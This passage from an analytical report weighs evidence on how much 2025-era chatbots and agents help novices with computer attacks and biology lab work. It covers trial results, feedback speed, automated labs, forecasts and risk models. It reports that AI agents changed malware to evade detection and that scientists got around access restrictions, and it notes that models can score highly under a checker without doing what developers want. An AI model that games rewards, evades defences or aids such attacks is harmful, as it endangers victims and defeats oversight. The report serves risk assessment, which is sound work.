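Among participants who reached the milestone, those with AI were less likely to finish the two harder tasks. This would be expected if AI helped people start but not finish. However, the numbers are small, and chance could easily produce both gaps. AI may also have helped weaker participants reach the milestone, where they then got stuck. That would lower the AI group's finishing rate from that point even if AI helped equally at every stage.

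The proportional-odds model that Hong and colleagues used for partial progress can't show whether AI helped more at the beginning of a task, because it estimates a single odds ratio for each task and assumes that it applies at every step. They could use it to test whether AI helped people get further, and found that it probably did. To test whether AI helped more at the beginning, researchers would have to let the effect vary by step, and so few people reached the later steps that the estimates would be very uncertain.

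The computer-attack trial has a similar weakness, since a gain in percentage points can shrink along a chain of steps even if AI helps equally at every step. The trial's larger early gains would be stronger evidence that AI helps more with early steps if its advantage also shrank when researchers counted only the people who had reached each question.

#### One generation of chatbots

The two trials were not independent tests of AI in general, because both gave participants OpenAI's o3 and models from Google's Gemini 2.5 series. *Script Kiddie Uplift* also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. A weakness common to 2025 models, such as losing track of a long task, could have produced the same pattern in both domains. In that case, the pattern would not be evidence of anything lasting about novices.

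Later results in computer security suggest that the pattern was temporary there. Sperisen and colleagues found that agents using 2026 models completed all the challenges from the trial, including the late stages that had defeated almost everyone. No novices took part, but difficulty in finishing those challenges no longer limited AI.

The experiment by Yu and colleagues tested human participants, all of whom got into the outer network whether or not they had an agent. The agent made a large difference only at the next stage. The participants were not novices, but the result shows that AI doesn't necessarily help people most at the start.

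The biology questions don't support a general rule either. The AI group's lead grew over time on most benchmarks. But on the long virology task, the two groups scored the same on the first part, and the control group was ahead overall from then on.

The most likely explanation is that chatbots in 2025 made it easier to begin unfamiliar work, but the hardest steps obscured or prevented gains in completion. This describes the two trials reasonably well, but it would be a mistake to assume that future models will also leave novices unable to finish.

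Researchers could test this directly by having participants start partway through a harmless project, with the earlier steps already done. Random assignment at that point would make the groups comparable, which they are not when only people who completed the earlier steps continue. If 78% finished without AI and 55% with it, as happened after the cloning milestone, about 60 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

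## How fast and clear feedback changes what novices gain

People who work with a chatbot try a step the AI suggests and report the result, and the AI then corrects its advice. If computer attacks are a special case, this feedback loop is a likely reason. The result of a step on a computer is visible at once, so a novice can make a lot of progress by trial and error, while cells in a laboratory may take days to show that something went wrong.

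The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Fast feedback also helps people without AI, and the trial results only partly fit the explanation. Automatic checks may matter more because they help the AI itself. Developers can train models on tasks that a program can score, and agents can use the same kind of check to finish a task without a skilled user. Both effects also apply to parts of biology.

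### Four versions of the loop

| | Security exercise | Computational biology step | Laboratory task | Written plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What responds | The target computer | Software, if the novice has any that can check the answer | Cells or molecules, which the novice examines by eye or with an instrument | Nothing |
| How soon | Usually seconds | Seconds with software; otherwise when later laboratory work fails | Hours to weeks | Never |
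| Cost of a failed try | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, unless the mistake reaches the laboratory | Materials and days of work | None |
| What a failure shows | Often an error message | Depends on the software | Often only that something went wrong | Nothing, because nobody tries the plan |

The form of feedback matters as well as its speed. A target computer responds in text, which a novice can paste in full into a chat without understanding it. In a laboratory, the novice has to notice that the cells look wrong, realize that this matters, and describe or photograph them. Many participants in the Active Site trial apparently never gave the models a photograph, so the models often had only a beginner's description.

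Slow feedback also limits how much AI can speed up trial and error. If a step in a security exercise takes ten minutes to plan and one minute to run, an eight-hour session allows 43 rounds. An AI that cuts planning to one minute raises this to 240. If a laboratory attempt takes one day to plan and three days to run, 39 days allow nine rounds. Even an AI that cut planning time to nothing would raise this only to 13. In a commentary summarized by the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网) in *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), Stanford biomedical data scientist James Zou similarly says that AI may design a promising molecule in minutes, but testing it still takes weeks or months and a lot of labour.

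Laboratory feedback isn't always that slow. In the trial's cloning task, Hong and colleagues let participants send off samples daily and returned the results within 24 hours. But this check came near the end of the bench work, and only participants who had produced a sample could use it.

The same task shows that a step done at a computer can have slow feedback. No program checked whether participants had chosen the right materials. They could discover a mistake only when the later work failed, and even then they might blame something else.

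Someone writing a plan can ask the AI to criticize it, but the criticism comes from the same model as the advice. If the model lacks the information needed to identify an unworkable idea, further conversation may not reveal the problem.

### How many tries people get

Novices who lose little by failing can try many times, which raises their chance of success even if their skill doesn't improve. Suppose every try has the same chance of success, p, and the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. All n tries fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 10%, three tries give a 27% chance of success and 20 tries give 88%.

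People without AI get the extra tries too. In the next table, AI doubles the chance of success on each try from 10% to 20%.

| Tries | Success without AI | Success with AI | Percentage-point difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 27% | 49% | 22 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 47% | 74% | 27 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 88% | 99% | 11 | 1.1 |

The uplift in percentage points grows until about the sixth try, then shrinks as the control group catches up. The risk ratio falls throughout. With enough quick tries, AI can look almost useless because nearly everyone eventually succeeds with or without it.

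AI may have helped novices succeed sooner in the laboratory trial's pipetting warm-up, which they could repeat quickly. Half of the AI group had succeeded by about day two and half of the control group by about day three, but the groups' final success rates were similar. One statistical test found a significant difference in speed and another did not.

Extra tries help little when each has almost no chance of success. If novices in RAND's trial of computer attacks made 20 independent attempts at a hard attack chain and fewer than 10% finished, each attempt had at most about a 0.5% chance of success. Quick feedback could not have helped many of them finish unless it also improved their next attempt.

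Feedback increases the uplift from AI only if the AI helps people try more often or learn more from each failure. For example, if two groups each have a 10% chance of succeeding on the first try, the chance might stay at 10% without AI but rise by 10 percentage points after every failure with AI. The groups would be level after one try, but after three, about 50% of the AI group and 27% of the control group would have succeeded. That whole difference depends on feedback from the failed tries.

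AI can also give better advice at the start, which helps more when novices get only a few tries. In the table, doubling the chance of success on each try adds 22 percentage points to the overall chance of success after three tries, but only 11 after 20. Slow feedback therefore protects against misuse mainly while the AI's advice is poor. Once the advice is good, a domain that allows only a few tries could show more uplift than one that allows many.

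### When trying again doesn't help

People who fail often repeat the same mistake, so their tries aren't independent. If half of a group has a 20% chance of success on each try and the other half has no chance because they misunderstood the task, the average chance is 10%. After 20 tries, 49% of the group will have succeeded, compared with 88% if everyone had an independent 10% chance on each try.

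The cloning task probably had some of this problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 people in the AI group used the wrong combination of materials in their last recorded attempt. A novice who didn't notice the mistake could have repeated the attempt with perfect technique and failed every time.

How much a longer trial would have helped depends on how common such repeated mistakes were. About 17% of all participants completed the cloning task, the rate expected if each person had three independent tries with a 6% chance of success. If tries were independent in this way, 20 of them would have raised completion to 71%. If most of the people who failed were stuck on a mistake they couldn't see, more tries would have added far less.

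People who succeeded at cloning needed a median of two attempts, with or without AI. This could mean that the group had time for only a few tries, or that a capable minority quickly got it right while others repeated their mistakes. These medians cover only people who succeeded, so they don't show how often the rest tried.

A failed try may also reveal nothing about its cause. Suppose a procedure has one of ten equally likely faults. A novice who learns from the failure which fault it is can succeed on the next try, but one who learns only that something went wrong, and can correct only one suspected fault at a time, will need 5.5 more tries on average.

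Two faults take much longer to find, because correcting only one still ends in failure. A novice who tests the 45 possible pairs one at a time will need 23 tries on average. That takes less than half an hour if each try lasts a minute, but about ten weeks if each lasts three days, which is longer than the whole Active Site trial. An AI that could diagnose faults from vague symptoms would therefore save a novice far more time in a laboratory than at a keyboard.

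### What the trials can show about feedback

No known study varies only the speed or clarity of feedback, and the existing trials differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of feedback.

Two results count against the simplest versions of the argument that fast feedback determines how much novices gain. Aguirre and colleagues measured only weak uplift even with fast feedback, so it is not enough by itself. Novices answering biology questions gained a lot without it, so it isn't necessary either, although they couldn't reliably tell which of their answers were right.

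People can also gain different amounts from the same feedback. Every team in Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest got the same kind of feedback, yet IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports sizeable productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less-skilled ones. This pattern fits the results for speed but not those for challenges solved, and the contest wasn't randomized. It is therefore only weak evidence that skill affects how well people use quick feedback.

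Researchers could fairly easily test the effect of feedback on AI uplift directly in computer security. They could randomly assign novices to work with or without AI, then delay the target's responses or hide its error messages for half of each group. If AI raised success from 20% to 40% with normal feedback and had no effect with delayed feedback, the study would need about 560 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in uplift. If the delay only halved the uplift, it would need about 2,400.

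Researchers could run the opposite test with a harmless biology task, telling half of the participants immediately whether they had chosen the right materials and leaving the others to find out in the laboratory. This would show whether immediate feedback helps people with AI more than people without it.

### Feedback while the AI is learning

The feedback a model gets during training may affect uplift more than anything the novice sees. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the model's attempts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that this method suits mathematics and coding because a program can often check whether an answer is correct. The scores are usually less noisy than human preferences, but the model may rarely succeed.

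The retry formula shows why easily repeated attempts matter here. A model that solves a problem once in every 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of producing at least one success to learn from in 1,000 tries. The chance is only 1% in ten tries, which might be all that a laboratory could manage.

Similar checks help when people use the model. In the retest by Sperisen and colleagues, the person's ability to learn from feedback hardly mattered because the agents ran the feedback loop themselves.

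This advantage doesn't extend to every task on a computer. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, finds that training is often limited by the difficulty of verifying what an agent did rather than by the agent's raw ability. Training on long tasks can stall or collapse when useful signals are rare and individual steps are hard to check. A long intrusion may therefore be much harder to train an agent on than a short security puzzle.

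*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested whether training on checkable tasks improves open-ended answers. Models trained with an automatic verifier scored about 30 to 35 on a benchmark of open-ended quality, while a model trained on chat requests, with a second model judging its answers, scored 61. Another model trained on 46 times as many checkable web questions still scored about 30. This is a reason to doubt that progress in hacking will by itself make models good at open-ended laboratory advice.

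But the same experiments suggest that automatic checks aren't essential for training. On the checkable tasks, models improved by similar amounts whether a verifier or the judging model scored their answers. Developers may therefore be able to improve models in fields without a perfect check if they have a good enough judge. The experiments used mathematics, web questions and chat, so it is uncertain how well this would work for laboratory advice.

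Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Their main evidence comes from AI research, where models have improved rapidly on tasks with easily verified results, but expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced in the first open-ended tests. This evidence is early, comes from one field and relies on expert judgment, but it supports caution about extrapolating from a benchmark to a project in which someone has to decide what is worth doing.

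That divide exists within biology as well as computing, so a task's field is a poor guide to how well a model will perform on it. Recent models beat experts on biology troubleshooting questions with an answer key, but the best agents did much worse in Gamow Labs' test of choosing what to do next in a research project.

### Degrees of checkability

An automatic check on a task can differ from the task's goal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models with reinforcement learning, rates this gap as small for mathematics problems with exact answers. It rates the gap as large for search behaviour and badly designed web tasks, where a model can score highly without doing what its developers want. Automatic checks make scoring easy and repeatable, but someone still has to establish that they measure the right thing.

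A security exercise has a clearer endpoint than a real attack. A real target contains no string planted to prove success, so an attacker has to judge whether access to one system is useful and what to try next. The computer still responds quickly, but its responses may not show whether the attacker is getting closer to the goal.

Failed attempts can also lead defenders to stop an attack. The targets in RAND's retest were passive, and Sperisen and colleagues recommend evaluations with active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Suppose each try has a 10% chance of success, and each failure carries a 20% chance that the defenders will shut the attacker out permanently. With no other limit on the number of tries, the chance of eventual success is 36%, whereas without defenders it would approach 100%.

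Laboratory work can have clear endpoints, such as the instrument readings in the Active Site trial. But novices benefit less from a clear measurement if it takes them days to make something to measure. A computational step could give them much faster feedback if they had software to check their work, or an agent that ran the check.

### Laboratories run by agents

Automation can also speed up the physical part of the loop. AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in *Nature* in November 2026, turns requests in ordinary language into experiments. According to a China Science Daily report, *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026), AutoDNA's AI agents search the literature, choose materials, design a procedure and write code for the instruments. They then run the experiment, analyse the results and revise the design.

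In one demonstration, AutoDNA stored digital information in DNA and recovered it exactly after 11,382 instrument operations. 新浪网 reports that the run took about 203.5 hours, or roughly one operation a minute. In another, the system adjusted a method for making DNA over several rounds and matched human experts' published results. This is good evidence that agents can learn from physical results, at least in a laboratory built for them.

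AutoDNA also replaces some slow feedback with fast feedback by testing its instrument code in a simulation. In one case, the simulation caught an attempt to take a reading before the sample was in the instrument. Such a test can prevent a wasted run, but it only checks whether the machines will carry out the procedure properly. The agents still have to wait for the real result to learn whether the biology works.

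Running many experiments at once is another way to compensate for slow feedback. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo that ran more than 36,000 tests in two months. The project reduced the cost of producing a protein by about 40% compared with an earlier benchmark. Its AI model could analyse new data and propose the next experiments within minutes.

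Running many tests in parallel makes n large in the retry formula, even if each test is slow. But the result of one test can't be used to design another that runs at the same time. Parallel testing therefore works well for comparing many versions of one reaction, and less well for a long procedure in which each step depends on the last.

AutoDNA still needed considerable human support. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) points out that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared materials and replenished supplies. They also helped with a few equipment failures and interpreted some results. During the data-storage run, people mainly cleared waste and restocked, but this doesn't include the work of creating the laboratory. Zou warns that without standard connections between agents and instruments, every such laboratory could become a custom engineering project.

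The demonstrations involved DNA and related molecules but not living cells, so they included nothing like the cell culture task in the Active Site trial. The research also didn't test novices. Turner notes that it doesn't establish that novices could do dangerous work with AutoDNA or measure how much help they would get.

A novice with access to such a laboratory would need much less manual skill, and the instruments would report results directly to the AI. The user would still have to ask for the right experiment, and the people running the laboratory could refuse to run it. Turner and Zou both recommend screening experiments before they start, because a simulation that checks the code for mistakes doesn't check whether the experiment is dangerous.

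## From a study result to the risk of a real attack

Random assignment supports conclusions about the study itself, but a claim about risk also requires an inference from the study's task to real attacks. Researchers call the strength of this inference external validity.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the harm to expect each year from one type of attack as a product of three factors:

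expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Most uplift studies measure only the success rate of attempts, and only on an artificial task. AI could also lead more people to try, let each attacker try more often, or make successful attacks more damaging. If AI raised the number of attempts, the success rate, and the damage per successful attack by 20% each, expected harm would rise by 73%, but a perfect study of success rates would find only a 20% increase. If nobody attempts an attack, even a huge increase in the success rate causes no harm.

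### What the tasks left out

Leaving a real-world condition out of a study can affect the success rate and the uplift differently. RAND's computer-attack exercises used undefended systems, so attackers would succeed less often against real targets. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 20% to 40% on undefended systems, and defenders would stop half of the attacks that succeed there. Real success would then rise from 10% to 20%. The uplift would be 10 percentage points instead of 20, but the risk ratio would still be 2.

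The ratio would change if defenders caught AI users more or less often than other attackers. An agent that tries hundreds of things may be easy to notice, but AI can also help attackers hide. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products had detected its tools and changed any that had been detected. Defenders have AI too, and Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of offence alone don't account for this.

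The Active Site trial gave participants an equipped and stocked laboratory. Suppose 25% of novices could set up such a laboratory without AI and 50% could with it, and 6% of those who succeeded in each group then finished the work. The trial would find no uplift, even though AI had doubled the share who could complete the whole project, from 1.5% to 3%. If AI didn't help people set up a laboratory, the trial would correctly estimate the ratio of success rates with and without AI, but greatly overstate how many people could succeed.

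| Difference between the studies and a real attack | Real success rate, compared with the study | Real uplift, compared with the study |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders respond (computer attacks) | Lower | Probably smaller in percentage points; ratio could go either way |
| Attackers must equip a laboratory | Lower | Unknown |
| Attackers can ask other people for help (laboratory) | Higher | Probably smaller, because people without AI need the help more |
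| Attackers can take months longer | Higher | Unknown |
| Attackers have more practice with AI and better tools | Higher with AI | Larger |
| Guardrails are on (laboratory) | Lower with AI, if the guardrails work | Smaller |
| Attackers have stronger motives | Probably higher | Unknown |

Nobody knows the combined effect of these biases. METR lists this as an open question about such trials and notes that outside developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

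### What forecasters made of the laboratory trial

One way to estimate what a study result means for the risk of a real attack is to ask informed people. Before the Active Site results came out, Parry and colleagues, from the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 77 people: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

The forecasters' median forecasts for completing the core tasks were 12% without AI and 27% with it, well above the actual 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, with 8% and 16%. The groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant.

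The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that led to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, nine raised them and 30 did not change them, and the median fell to 0.2%.

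Parry and colleagues then asked about hypothetical results from repeating the trial with newer models. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold uplift, the median outbreak risk would be 0.7%, a little more than double the original 0.3%. If 50% succeeded with AI, the median would be 1.3%.

These answers make sense if forecasters think novices account for only part of the risk. If a share *s* of the risk rises fivefold and the rest doesn't change, the total rises by a factor of 1 + 4*s*. An increase from 0.3% to 0.7% implies that *s* is about one-third, and the answer for 50% success implies nearly the same share. The remaining risk would come from sources such as laboratory accidents, states and trained scientists. This is only a rough reading, because medians needn't match any one person's reasoning, and some forecasters may have taken a better result for novices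 as a sign that AI would help experts too.

Such forecasts are most useful as a record of what people believed before they saw the evidence. They show that the trial was a surprise, and that most forecasters thought it should change their view of outbreak risk only slightly. They are much weaker as estimates of the risk, because nobody can check them in a reasonable time. A yearly risk of 0.3% means about one outbreak every 330 years, and 0.7% means about one every 140, so the absence of an outbreak in 2028 would fit either figure.

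Predicting the trial well is also a different skill from predicting outbreaks. The 15 forecasters who best predicted the trial's results gave a lower median risk than the full group, 0.18% before the results and 0.10% afterwards, but this doesn't show that they were right. The forecasters' answers were much closer together in the second survey, but by then they had seen one another's estimates as well as the results, so some of that agreement may reflect people moving towards the group.

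The same people made one prediction that researchers can test. They expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. The 2026 figure may be too low, because fixing the models' bad advice on one step could plausibly have raised the 2025 result to about 10%.

### Experts or novices?

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) explicitly models the step from uplift to risk for epidemics caused deliberately by individuals or very small groups. The model combines the number of people with various levels of training, the share who could make a virus, the share who would try, the chance that the authorities would stop them, and the chance that an attack would start an epidemic.

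In the main scenario, AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a complex virus, and also helps attackers with planning. The estimated yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, with wide 90% ranges of 0.02% to 1.4% before the increase and 0.15% to 13% after it. Eleven reviewers gave somewhat lower medians, 0.1% and 0.6%. The Active Site trial suggests that mid-2025 models fell short of this scenario, because the upper end of its 95% interval for the core tasks was only 6.9 percentage points, and those tasks were easier than making a complex virus from start to finish.

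Critics often object that novice trials study the wrong people. Experts know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so they should benefit from a better model first. Some past biological attackers had graduate degrees or research careers. On this view, by the time a trial finds novice uplift, models may already have been helping more dangerous people for years.

The usual reply is that there are far more novices, and a tiny fraction of a very large group can outnumber a larger fraction of a small one. The next table uses Righetti's inputs to show when this matters. Its last two columns multiply the number of capable people in each group by the model's assumed rate of attempts, ignoring the chance that the authorities would stop an attacker.

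| Group | People | Able to make a virus, before and after AI help | Share of capable attempts before AI help | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 20%, then 40% | 53% | 9% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1%, then 11% | 35% | 69% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, then 1% | 12% | 21% |

The specialists are less than 0.1% of the people, but they account for about half of the capable attempts before AI provides much help. With the help in Righetti's scenario, they account for fewer than one in ten. Both sides of the argument can therefore be right, because expert uplift matters more while only trained people can use the help, and novice uplift matters more once a model can teach the skills.

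Righetti's model relies on subjective guesses, including that, before AI help, a specialist is ten times as likely as a graduate to attempt an attack. It also assumes that every epidemic does the same expected damage. If a specialist's attack were ten times as harmful as anyone else's, specialists would still account for about half of the expected harm after AI help.

Neither group covers everyone of concern. Chan and colleagues note that organized groups can pool skills, and that insiders can bypass checks that would stop an outsider. States may gain less in relative terms because they already have experts, but even a modest improvement could matter more in their case. The review recommends reporting uplift separately for different kinds of user, which seems much better than using one group to represent them all.

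Trials with experts are harder to run because experts are scarce and differ greatly from one another, and because success in original research is harder to define than success in an established procedure. If each expert worked both with and without AI, as ten of the novices in the benchmark study did, differences between experts would matter much less.

### Misuse that companies have observed

Records of real misuse avoid the problem of artificial tasks but have no control group. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's intent and skill, the model's capacity to help, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period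 to 56% in the second.

The score measures how worrying a case is, and a skilled attacker who would have succeeded without AI can score highly. The researchers also chose accounts they had enough detail on, so the sample may not represent all the banned accounts, let alone all attackers. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Suppose there were 200 serious and 200 minor attackers in each half of the year. If the company documented 50 serious and 100 minor ones in the first half, then 125 and 100 in the second, the serious share of documented attackers would rise from 33% to 56% without any change in the attackers themselves.

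Most accounts used AI to prepare attacks, and only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. This resembles the trials in which AI seemed to help more with early steps. But attackers who never get into a network have no reason to ask for help moving through one, so the low figure doesn't show that AI is less useful for that step.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report defines uplift as the additional harm that AI makes possible, judged by an attack's speed, scale and depth. It describes individuals running campaigns that, in the investigators' view, would have required many skilled people a year earlier. In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing login credentials covering more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI very likely made a difference there, but the investigators had to estimate what the attackers would have done without it.

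The report's five biology cases provide even less evidence about novices, because they all involve working scientists. Some were studying viruses and others toxins, and in every case people got around Anthropic's access restrictions. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm. In one case, its filters kept a researcher on weaker models, and the company judged the help mainly clerical. In another, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. That probably saved time, but no one measured how long the scientist would have taken without AI or how good the result would have been.

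Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar quoted by Gounder (2026) in *Anthropic report*, was also cautious, saying it was impossible to tell whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. Scientists might evade the access restrictions to keep their work secret, or simply to use the best tools available. Anthropic says the cases in its report aren't typical misuse. A separate 30-day search found about 35 research efforts linked to state institutions of concern, most of them ordinary civilian science.

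The lack of novices among the five cases doesn't show that novices gain nothing from AI. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, and its filters are meant to stop novices from getting help with known biological weapons. If the filters work, the company's records can't show what novices would have achieved with that help.

### Trials that keep pace with new models

More trials would reduce the reliance on judgement, but they take too long to run before every release. Luca Righetti, who helped to run the Active Site trial, says in a post for METR that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it. Four frontier models came out during that trial. Finding people who could run the trial was a bigger obstacle than its cost of $1.9 million, which was less than the cost of the LAB-Bench biology benchmark, about $2.9 million.

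Righetti wants to use twice-yearly trials to check benchmarks. Companies could then use the benchmarks for every model released between trials. The plan would work only if a company could tighten a model's safeguards after release, which is impossible once people have downloaded an open-weight model. Filters also take months to build, so Righetti argues that companies should have them ready before a trial shows they are needed.

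Researchers can use a benchmark in place of a trial only if they know how uplift changes as benchmark scores rise. One trial measures uplift at only one score. A second trial the size of Active Site's would have an 80% chance of detecting a change in uplift on the core tasks only if the change were nearly 20 percentage points. Testing an old and a new model in the same trial would reduce this to about 15 points, because researchers could compare the two AI groups directly. To detect smaller changes, researchers would need to make regular trials larger than Active Site's or combine the results of several.

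Small trials can be finished before a model launches, but they can't measure uplift reliably. If Reflection AI tested Beam on 20 people, for example, a single submission could substantially change a group's average.

### Turning benchmark scores into estimates of harm

Some researchers use benchmark scores to estimate uplift that nobody has measured. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general approach, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine types of cyberattack.

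1. For each type of attack, the researchers estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success, all without useful AI. They take these figures from past incidents and expert review.
2. They rank the tasks in a benchmark by difficulty. One of their two benchmarks has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and the other has 40 real software flaws.
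3. They ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty.
4. They draw values at random from the experts' ranges thousands of times and multiply them, which gives a range for yearly losses.

With the AI systems of late 2025, estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. AI did not consistently help either weak or strong attackers more. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

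The third step is the weakest, because no verifiable data connect a benchmark score with a change in real attacks. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine covered only one scenario, which required 50 estimates from each expert. A language model simulated five experts for the other eight scenarios. On the scenario that both covered, the human experts predicted much larger increases in risk than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large.

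The models probably overestimate the risk because they leave out any new defences and assume that attackers can get past all safeguards. A separate problem is that the benchmark, capture-the-flag exercises, may soon be too easy to measure further progress, according to Sperisen and colleagues.

Anterola and colleagues tried the same basic approach in computer security and biology. For computer attacks, they could start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (90% interval $100 billion to $1 trillion). In 2024, the FBI alone received 859,532 complaints reporting $16.6 billion in losses. Tests of agents on simulated networks also gave some indication of what AI could do. The researchers still had to choose illustrative values for much of their risk model, including how much more harm would follow if a developer released an AI model's weights.

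In biology, they found the evidence too limited to support any figure. Deliberate epidemics are too rare to provide an observed yearly rate, so Righetti had to derive a baseline of 0.15% a year, or one in almost 700 years, from case studies, comparisons with other rare events and expert opinion. Trials of novices doing laboratory work are also few and slow, and nobody can safely test a complete attack.

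Computer security therefore has much better data on how often attacks happen and what they cost, but predicting uplift from a benchmark score depends on expert judgement in both fields. Most experts misjudged even the result of the Active Site trial, which should have been far easier to predict. In cyber, modellers can at least compare their predictions with later losses, but estimates of those losses are so uncertain that even a doubling might be hard to detect.
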